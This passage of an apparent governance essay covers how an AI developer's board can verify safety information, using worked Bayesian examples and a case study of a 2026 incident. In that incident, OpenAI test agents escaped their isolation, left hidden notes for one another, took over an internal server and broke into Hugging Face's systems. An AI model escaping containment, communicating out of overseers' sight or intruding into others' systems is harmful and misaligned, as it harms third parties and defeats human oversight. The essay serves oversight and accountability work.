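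Other differences make AI assessors look more trustworthy than Gujarat's auditors. The AI assessors publish their methods and limits, and they care a great deal about their reputation among other researchers. The old audit reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that had little way to tell they were false. METR's pilot at Anthropic also found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about, which an assessor trying to please its host might not have reported.

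The remedies are harder to copy for AI. An engineer can measure the soot from a chimney again and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for deception by an AI model, and two honest assessors could reach different conclusions. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can assess the most advanced models. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the main result doesn't show how much each change contributed or whether one alone would help.

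Even so, a board can adopt a version of all three. It can choose the assessor itself, from a list that managers may comment on but not veto. It can pay from its own budget, with the fee fixed before work starts and a contract long enough that one critical report doesn't end it. And it can ask a second organisation to repeat some of the tests without knowing the first one's results. Suppose an assessor has run 100 tests and wrongly recorded a pass in 20 of them. If a second assessor repeats ten tests chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the wrong results is about 90%. Repeating ten tests costs far less than a second full assessment, and an assessor who knows that some tests will be repeated has a good reason to be careful with all 100.

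## Cross-checking sources that disagree

A board that uses several sources will eventually find that two of them disagree. Managers may report that staff ran a required safety test, while a whistleblower writes that nobody did. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check important information but don't explain how. The six steps below suit most disputes about what happened at a developer, and a board with good access to staff and records can often complete them within a few days.

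### From a dispute to a decision

1. State the claim in a form that evidence could disprove. "The safety team cut corners" could survive almost any discovery. "Nobody ran the required hacking test on the release version before June 1" would not survive a single dated log.

2. List the people who would know first-hand, before interviewing anyone. For the hacking test, they might be the engineer assigned to run it and the technician who manages the computers it runs on. With a list, members are less likely to stop asking as soon as they hear what they expected.

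3. Trace each account to its origin. The head of safety may be relying on a checklist that a project manager filled in from the original plan, and the whistleblower may have heard the story over lunch. If several accounts lead back to one person, the board has one source.

4. Find a record that predates the dispute. Automatic records of computer use are especially good, because nobody wrote them with an argument in mind. A memo that a manager writes after the complaint arrives is only another account.

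5. Put the finding to the people it accuses, with enough detail for them to answer it and a short deadline.

6. Decide, and write down how confident the board is and what evidence would change its mind.

The first step sometimes ends the dispute by showing that both accounts are true. Staff may have run the hacking test, as managers say, but never on the release version, as the whistleblower says.

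Boards can learn from how courts treat hearsay. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge excluded parts of Tasha McCauley's testimony that quoted a newspaper article about Altman's removal, because none of the witnesses had written the article (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). The judge allowed questions to Helen Toner about an article that Toner and McCauley had written. A board doesn't have to follow courtroom rules and can use a newspaper story as a lead. But it should not treat the story as confirmation of what its own sources said, since the reporter may have spoken to the same people.

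Boards may be tempted to skip the fifth step when the accused person is powerful. OpenAI's directors skipped it in 2023. According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale later found that they had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to address their concerns. The directors had reason not to warn him early, but his answers might have shown which of the second-hand claims in Sutskever's memo were weak. A board in this position can secure the records first, then give the person a few hours to respond instead of a few days.

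How confident the board needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A 40% chance that staff skipped a test could justify delaying a launch for a week, but not dismissing the manager responsible.

### A skipped test in numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can help a board decide how much weight to give each source. The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody seems to have measured them at AI developers.

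In a hypothetical set of 1,000 releases, each with one required test, staff skip the test in 100 cases and run it in 900. Before any evidence comes in, the chance that they skipped it is therefore 10%. The table shows the cases that fit each new piece of evidence. The last three rows are alternatives, and each starts from the whistleblower's report.

| Evidence | Skipped tests that fit | Completed tests that fit | Chance that staff skipped the test |
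|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Managers say staff ran it | 70 (70%) | 882 (98%) | 7% |
| A whistleblower says staff skipped it | 21 (30% of 70) | 26.5 (3% of 882) | 44% |
| A second employee independently agrees | 8.4 (40% of 21) | 2.1 (8% of 26.5) | 80% |
| The test log is missing | 20.0 (95% of 21) | 1.3 (5% of 26.5) | 94% |
| The test log is present | 1.1 (5% of 21) | 25.1 (95% of 26.5) | 4% |

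The managers' assurance barely changes the chance that staff skipped the test, because managers would usually give it even if staff had skipped it. The whistleblower's report changes that chance much more, because an employee is ten times as likely to make it when staff skipped the test as when they ran it. The chance is still below 50% because staff run the test far more often than they skip it.

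If a second employee agrees with the whistleblower and found out independently, the chance that the claim is true rises from 44% to 80%. If the second employee is only repeating what the whistleblower said, the chance stays at 44%. The board often won't know which is the case. If the two are equally likely, the chance rises only to about 51%.

The log is the best check because it is useful whether or not it shows that the test was run. Suppose the board acts on whichever answer seems more likely. After the whistleblower's report, it would assume that staff ran the test and be wrong 44% of the time. Asking an independent second employee reduces the error rate to 31%. Most of the time that employee won't confirm the story, which lowers the chance of a skipped test only from 44% to 34%. Checking the log reduces the error rate to 5%, and finding a log usually takes less time than arranging an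 interview.

Different assumptions change the results considerably:

| Assumption | After the whistleblower | Log missing | Log present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 44% | 94% | 4% |
| Staff skip 2% of tests, not 10% | 13% | 73% | 1% |
| Staff skip 30% of tests | 75% | 98% | 14% |
| False reports are more common (10%, not 3%) | 19% | 82% | 1% |
| Logs go missing for 30% of completed tests | 44% | 72% | 5% |
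| Staff create a false log for 40% of skipped tests | 44% | 90% | 25% |

After the whistleblower's report, the probability that the test was skipped ranges from 13% to 75%, so a board that stopped there would mostly be relying on its own assumptions. A missing log points to a skipped test in every row, but an existing log is reassuring only if staff can't create one afterwards. Members should therefore find out who can edit the logging system before they rely on it.

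The calculation also depends on the log and the whistleblower being separate sources. If she couldn't find the log and concluded from this that staff had skipped the test, the board learns little by looking in the same place and finding nothing. The board should ask her how she knows before it chooses a check. Here, the records of computer use would be a better choice, because they would show whether the test ran even if somebody lost the log.

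### When opposed sources reveal the truth

Hearing from people who want different outcomes can help a board that knows little about the subject. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies sources who try to influence a decision and can hide facts but not invent them, because the decision-maker can verify what they say. A board that understands the subject and its sources' motives may not need opposed sources, because it can infer the hidden facts from what its sources leave out. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the sources' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the need for such knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that for interests to be opposed enough, at least one source must want the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is.

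Suppose the head of product wants to launch a model, the head of security wants to wait, and both know its score on a safety test. The head of product will show the board a good score and the head of security will show it a bad one, so the board will learn the score even if its members had never heard of the test. But if both executives had approved a shortcut in how staff ran the test, neither would want to mention it, even if they disagreed fiercely at the board meeting.

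*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers how to get people to look for the facts in the first place. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains the argument. Outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the quality of the information behind it, so it is easier to reward investigators for the decision. But a single investigator who finds one strong argument on each side leaves the decision unchanged, just like an investigator who finds nothing.

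For example, an investigator might earn a bonus if the board changes its release plan in either direction. A search for reasons to release the model more widely succeeds half the time, and so does a search for reasons to restrict it. An investigator who does only one of these searches earns the bonus half the time. Doing both takes more work but doesn't raise that chance, because half the time the searches both succeed or both fail, and the board keeps its plan.

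If the board assigns each side of the question to a different person and pays each a bonus when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search for evidence. Searching gives each person a 25% chance of the bonus, which they can't earn otherwise. An AI developer could apply this by assigning a team to find reasons against a release. The model assumes that nobody can forge evidence, so the board should reward that team only for problems that other engineers can reproduce. Otherwise, the team may submit many weak objections.

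Sources with opposing interests can't check each other if their information comes from the same place. For example, the heads of product and security may both rely on a dashboard that leaves out abandoned tests. Formal reviews have the same weakness. Schuett describes a framework for coordinating internal and outside reviewers, which can prevent gaps and duplicated work. Coordination saves money, but reviewers who divide the work can't check each other. For the few claims that matter most, a board should pay for some duplication and ask the reviewers to use different evidence.

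Sources can also collude. Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* models advisers who can lie but face a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Consulting several of them privately can reveal the truth, but not if they can discuss their plans first. The only simple arrangement in the model that works well and resists collusion is to hear people with opposed interests openly, one after the other. The first speaker's report determines how much the second has to prove. Vaccari assumes that everyone consulted knows the truth, which is often not the case for the risks of a new AI system.

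A whistleblower can't safely argue with her manager in front of a board, but a board member can present the claim without naming her. Private interviews are still useful before the open discussion, ideally all on one day so that interviewees have less time to agree on a story. Job titles can make sources look more opposed than they are. If the head of security and another department head disagree about a launch but both own shares whose value depends on it, the head of security may give in sooner than the board expects.

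The order in which a board hears the two sides also matters. Beniers and colleagues note that someone inclined to keep things as they are can save effort by hearing the case for change first and seeking counterarguments only if that case is good. For a safety committee, that means the people who want to launch speak first. They also show that investigating one side after the other makes it cheaper to motivate the investigators, but it slows the decision, or leaves some facts undiscovered if time is limited.

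Even perfectly opposed sources can't reveal a fact that neither has. In that case, the board needs a new test or measurement, and more argument will only delay it.

### Why splitting the difference fails

When a positive report and a negative one conflict, splitting the difference can give a board an answer that neither source believes. Suppose managers say that a safety monitor ran all day, and a whistleblower says it was off for six hours. A board that assumes it was off for three hours will punish people for something that didn't happen if managers are right, and will treat the problem as half as large as it was if the whistleblower is right.

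The 44% in the example above came from how often the managers and the whistleblower would each make their claim if it were false, not from a compromise between them. When false reports became more common, the figure fell to 19%, although neither side had changed its story.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose four agents escaped this year. If managers and a critic both report four, the average is four. A critic who expects the board to average the two reports can say 12 and raise the result to eight. Managers who expect this can say zero and lower it to six. Both reports are then less accurate, and the board's estimate is too high by two.

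Averaging makes sense when people with similar information separately estimate an uncertain number, such as how many weeks a repair will take, but not when they describe a past event that only one of them saw.

### When to bring in an investigator

If simpler checks fail, or the accused person controls the records and the staff, a board can hire outsiders to investigate. This should usually be the last step, because an investigation takes months and, if poorly designed, can fail to answer the original question. WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal had both problems.

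The review began on December 8, 2023, after OpenAI had already agreed to rehire Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* reports that Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, and Larry Summers, another member, chose WilmerHale after interviewing several leading law firms. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined the concerns people had raised with the old board and other issues it came across. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that the review took three months and that Altman regained his board seat on the day OpenAI announced its completion.

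WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also ruled out several other reasons for the board's decision: worries about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told customers, business partners and investors.

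That list does not include Altman's statements to the directors, which were what they had complained about. When they publicly announced his dismissal, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). WilmerHale concluded that the announcement accurately described the directors' reasons, but the directors could still have been mistaken about the facts. Readers of OpenAI's summary can't tell whether the firm thought Altman had misled the board, or about what.

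The public also has little beyond the summary, because OpenAI did not publish the full findings. Taylor said the review found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Those words do not appear in the written summary, and outsiders can't check what else OpenAI left out. In contrast, Wells Fargo's directors published their investigators' report, including facts that embarrassed named executives.

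Before his trial, Musk similarly argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to examine the review's scope and independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). He also said jurors might rely on the law firm's reputation instead of judging the facts. Musk runs a competitor and wanted to win his case, but his point about reputation applies equally to a board that hires a famous firm.

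The judge, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, partly agreed. She allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm, because that would have required a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. She did not find that the investigation was biased or wrong.

In OpenAI's defence, it said it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that many employees and former directors had cooperated. The directors unanimously concluded that Altman was the right leader. They included Adam D'Angelo, who had helped dismiss him and was the only director to stay on. D'Angelo's agreement is meaningful support, although he and Taylor each ran a company with a chatbot that relied partly on OpenAI's technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's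 *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The new board also had an interest in showing that it was right to keep Altman.

The review may have been much more useful to OpenAI's directors than to the public, since the lawyers briefed a board committee several times. But a new SSC member would not learn from the summary whether Altman had misdescribed the company's safety processes.

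A board can avoid much of this by writing down the disputed claims before the investigation starts and, as with a whistleblower report, asking for a finding on each. For example, investigators can check whether the chief executive told the directors that the DSB had approved a particular model, and whether it had. Once the directors have the facts, they should decide for themselves whether his conduct required his removal. Directors who took no part in the dispute should choose the investigators, who should also write the public summary and state what kinds of information they omitted.

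### When there is no time to find out

A board that has to decide about a launch on Friday can't wait for a three-month investigation, but it may still have time for the most useful check. In the worked example, looking for the log helped more than interviewing another employee, and a board member could ask for the log in a phone call.

If the conflict remains, the board should compare the harm from the two mistakes. Suppose a week's delay does 1 unit of harm, and launching without the required test does 10 units on average. If the week gives staff time to run the test and fix what it finds, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that they skipped it is above 10%. With only the managers' assurance, the chance is 7%, so the board would let the launch go ahead. After the whistleblower's report it is 44%, so the board should wait, even though the report is more likely to be wrong than right.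 If the log is then found, the chance falls to 4% and the launch can proceed.

The consequences of trusting the wrong source are hard to estimate, but the board can often choose a step that it can reverse, such as postponing a release or limiting it to a few customers. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, holding back larger versions until it could see whether people misused the smaller ones. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access later. It can't recall a model once it has published the files that let anyone run a copy, so a board should demand much stronger evidence before allowing that.

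Delaying a launch is not always the cautious choice. If the new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the one customers already use, waiting leaves them exposed for longer. If the disputed risk comes from how staff use the model inside the company, the board would need to pause that use, because postponing the public launch would not address the risk.

It often helps to judge the model and the people separately. If nobody can establish whether staff ran a test, staff can run it now while someone from outside the team watches. The result may settle whether the model is ready, even if the board needs longer to work out whether a manager lied. The board should still finish that enquiry, because it will have to rely on the manager's word again.

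Cross-checking sources doesn't help if the board can't meet in time to act. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board can't respond properly to an emergency if it can hold emergency meetings only at the company's request, and that requiring too large a majority can bias it towards inaction. Meta's Oversight Board normally requires eight weeks' notice for meetings in person but only two days for remote ones, and it can waive the two days in an imminent emergency. A safety committee could go further and let any two members pause a release for 72 hours without a full vote. Those members should have to name the evidence they are waiting for, and the pause should end automatically unless the full committee extends it.

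## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's safety committee

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a good test of the sources described so far because OpenAI later published dates for most of what its staff had noticed. People at OpenAI saw warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in, but none of the company's main accounts says when the SSC first heard of them.

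### Who knew what

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents got around their isolation and left one another notes on an internal server | A team that saw an agent doing this |
| June 27 | An alert led on-call staff to similar notes in a test of hacking ability | The on-call staff, who advised that stopping the test was not required |
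| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocked out the server, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | The leaders handling the incident, who did not know about the notes |
| July 7 | Tests of hacking ability resumed | OpenAI does not name who approved this |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Staff, who asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data |
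| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack | The security team, then executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI made its role public | Everyone |

According to OpenAI, one team saw warning signs during training in May, and on-call staff decided a month later not to stop a different exercise. The short summary at the top of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, describes OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run. This can mislead readers into thinking that one group knowingly let an escape continue.

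OpenAI has not published the papers the SSC received in these months, so the suggestions below about what each source could have shown the committee are inferences.

### What the SSC could have learned before July

A management report in late May would probably not have helped, since the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the notes in July. A whistleblower report was also unlikely. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to report possible misconduct even if they are unsure it qualifies, and also covers AI safety concerns. But an engineer who sees a model do something odd, and doesn't think any colleague did anything wrong, may never think to use it.

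The SSC would have been more likely to learn about the notes through a conversation. If a member had asked that team about near misses, somebody might well have mentioned an agent that left notes for other agents. The member still might not have seen why this mattered, because the first note only asked for a missing file and could easily have seemed funny.

Internal audit could have found a weakness without anyone understanding the notes. OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests behind this incident. An auditor who compared a list of all test runs with a list of monitored runs would have found the gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic,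 because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

By June 27 there was probably also a document the SSC could have requested. If the on-call staff filed an incident ticket about what they saw, it would have described both the notes and the decision to let the test continue. They presumably did not rate the ticket as severe, so a member who read every severe ticket and sampled the rest would probably have missed it. The SSC would have done better to ask for every ticket in which a model acted outside its test environment, whatever its rating.

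A duty to report such events within 72 hours, as proposed earlier for a board's terms, would have had the same effect. If the 72 hours had started on May 26, when agents first got onto the internet through the server, the SSC would have heard by May 29, 43 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If they had started on June 27, it would have heard by June 30, a week before the tests resumed.

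Even with a 72-hour rule, the committee might have done nothing. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, the rule would have produced a stream of reports, most of them about events with no serious consequences, and part-time directors might have stopped reading them closely. Somebody working for the committee would have had to compare the May and June reports.

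The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so assessors who test models remotely before launch would have had no chance to see it. Outside assessors could have helped only if they worked inside the company, and OpenAI did not announce its first embedded assessments until November.

### A truthful report that would have misled

If managers had written to the SSC on July 7, they could have truthfully reported that agents in a hacking test had taken control of an internal server, that staff had shut it down, fixed the weakness and warned the supplier, and that testing had resumed. Most readers would have thought the matter closed.

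The managers would not have been hiding anything, because the company had not understood its own evidence. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident were unaware of both the notes and their significance. But the on-call staff had seen the notes eight days earlier, and the team in May had seen them before that.

Any one of three steps might have connected the separate pieces of information: requesting every earlier ticket about the same server, calling the people who responded on June 27, or having an engineer ask why agents that should have been working alone were so busy on one shared machine. The SSC could take these steps routinely, without suspecting anybody, whenever managers report that they have closed an incident.

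The claim that leaders didn't know comes from OpenAI, which benefits from it because ignorance looks better than recklessness, and outsiders have not tested it. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the signs in May, the decision on June 27 and the server failure. SSC members can check the claim by finding out who received the June 27 alert, who opened any ticket about it, and whether anyone forwarded it to a leader before July 7.

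Reuters has alleged that OpenAI's leaders knew for weeks about a separate incident, involving the company's models and a wiki, and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI regarded the wiki activity as another example of misbehaviour it had already documented in its research. If Reuters is right, the SSC needed a source that the leaders did not control to learn about the wiki incident. On OpenAI's account, nobody was concealing the relevant facts before the Hugging Face attack, but the SSC still needed someone to connect them.

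### Was the restart a mistake?

OpenAI admits that it missed chances to act sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should" instead of "could". The blog post's wording is a much fuller admission, and a director who had read only the technical report would have missed it.

Not For Private Gain goes further and argues that the details strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It points to the advice of June 27, the restart on July 7 and the missing monitors. The argument is weaker for May than hindsight makes it seem, because at that point one team had seen some odd behaviour and no outsider had suffered harm. The restart is much harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by July 5 that agents had taken control of one of its servers and resumed the tests two days later.

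In the company's defence, staff had blocked the routes they knew about, and the agents then used a separate flaw that nobody had known about. But a model that has found one unknown flaw may well find another, so fixing the first one was weak evidence that the next test would be safe. An SSC member who knew about the takeover but not the notes could have made this point.

OpenAI's own standards have since moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Read literally, this proposal would not have covered the July restart, because that was a test of finished behaviour and not a training run. The SSC could ask for the same documentation before staff restart a test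 that has gone wrong.

On July 16, after the break-in, Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A committee that had heard about the server takeover would have had another chance to act that day, by asking whether the agent was one of OpenAI's. An earlier answer would have come too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face, but it might have stopped the agents still active in OpenAI's own network from gaining further access on July 19.

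### What OpenAI has disclosed about the SSC

The SSC knew about the incident by July 21. In its statement that day, OpenAI (2026) said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new controls and their impact. On July 24 a spokesperson said the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28 OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of internal safety leaders who advise management.

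The August documents contain less about the SSC. The technical report describes response teams that reported regularly to executives. It mentions the SSC only in a closing paragraph, as the body that provides independent oversight of safety and security. The blog post does not mention the committee. Neither document covers what the committee's members knew in May, June or early July.

If the SSC heard nothing, the formal process for involving it may help explain why. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and the SSC oversees those decisions. On June 27, on-call staff were deciding. If nobody sent the question to the advisory group, the leaders made no decision for the SSC to oversee. This is again an inference, and managers may have told the committee informally.

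Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether the SSC played any role in the events before the attack, or whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. The group's complaint that OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board is now out of date. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined that board on September 9, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year since restructuring. His background could help the nonprofit judge an incident like this one. But the published agreement gives only the SSC's chair the right to attend the for-profit company's board meetings, so Christiano may depend on Kolter for news.

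The SSC's part in the investigation is also a problem because the investigators need to establish what the committee heard and what it did in response, and its members are witnesses to that. They should give the relevant dates and papers to someone who was not on the committee at the time. Managers may claim that some findings are privileged because CrowdStrike and other experts assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers, so the SSC should also ask for the original tickets and alerts.

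### The missing annual report

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the for-profit company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. The first report was due around late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December, so the report has not yet shown what the SSC knew.

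Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use this report to explain how the SSC was involved in the decisions that led to the attack, how the company kept the committee informed as staff discovered each incident, and what the committee did in response. These are the right questions, but critics are asking them, and OpenAI could publish a progress report without answering them. The for-profit company also writes the report, so even a full answer would be management's description of how well it informed its overseers.

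The SSC could settle most of this by publishing the dates on which it first heard about the notes, the June 27 decision and the server takeover. Regulators may establish those dates first. California's attorney general has investigated the incident and sued, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

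### New deadlines for reporting incidents

Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the on-call staff let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would stop it by default if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may approve a restart. The plan sets no deadline for telling the SSC.

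On September 16 OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. It is unclear whether this process requires anyone to notify the SSC, or how soon. The committee should get a notification requirement and a deadline in writing, because a company can meet every deadline for informing the public and still tell its directors late.

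The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Under the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on July 20, when it connected its agents to the attack, the deadline would have been July 25. But staff had found on July 5 that agents had taken over the server, and counting from then, the deadline would have been July 10, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Lawyers could argue over whether the takeover was serious enough to count, and Constantin's article raises the possibility that Europe's rules don't cover the internal model. A duty to tell the SSC within 72 hours would avoid both arguments, because the period would start with the model's behaviour.
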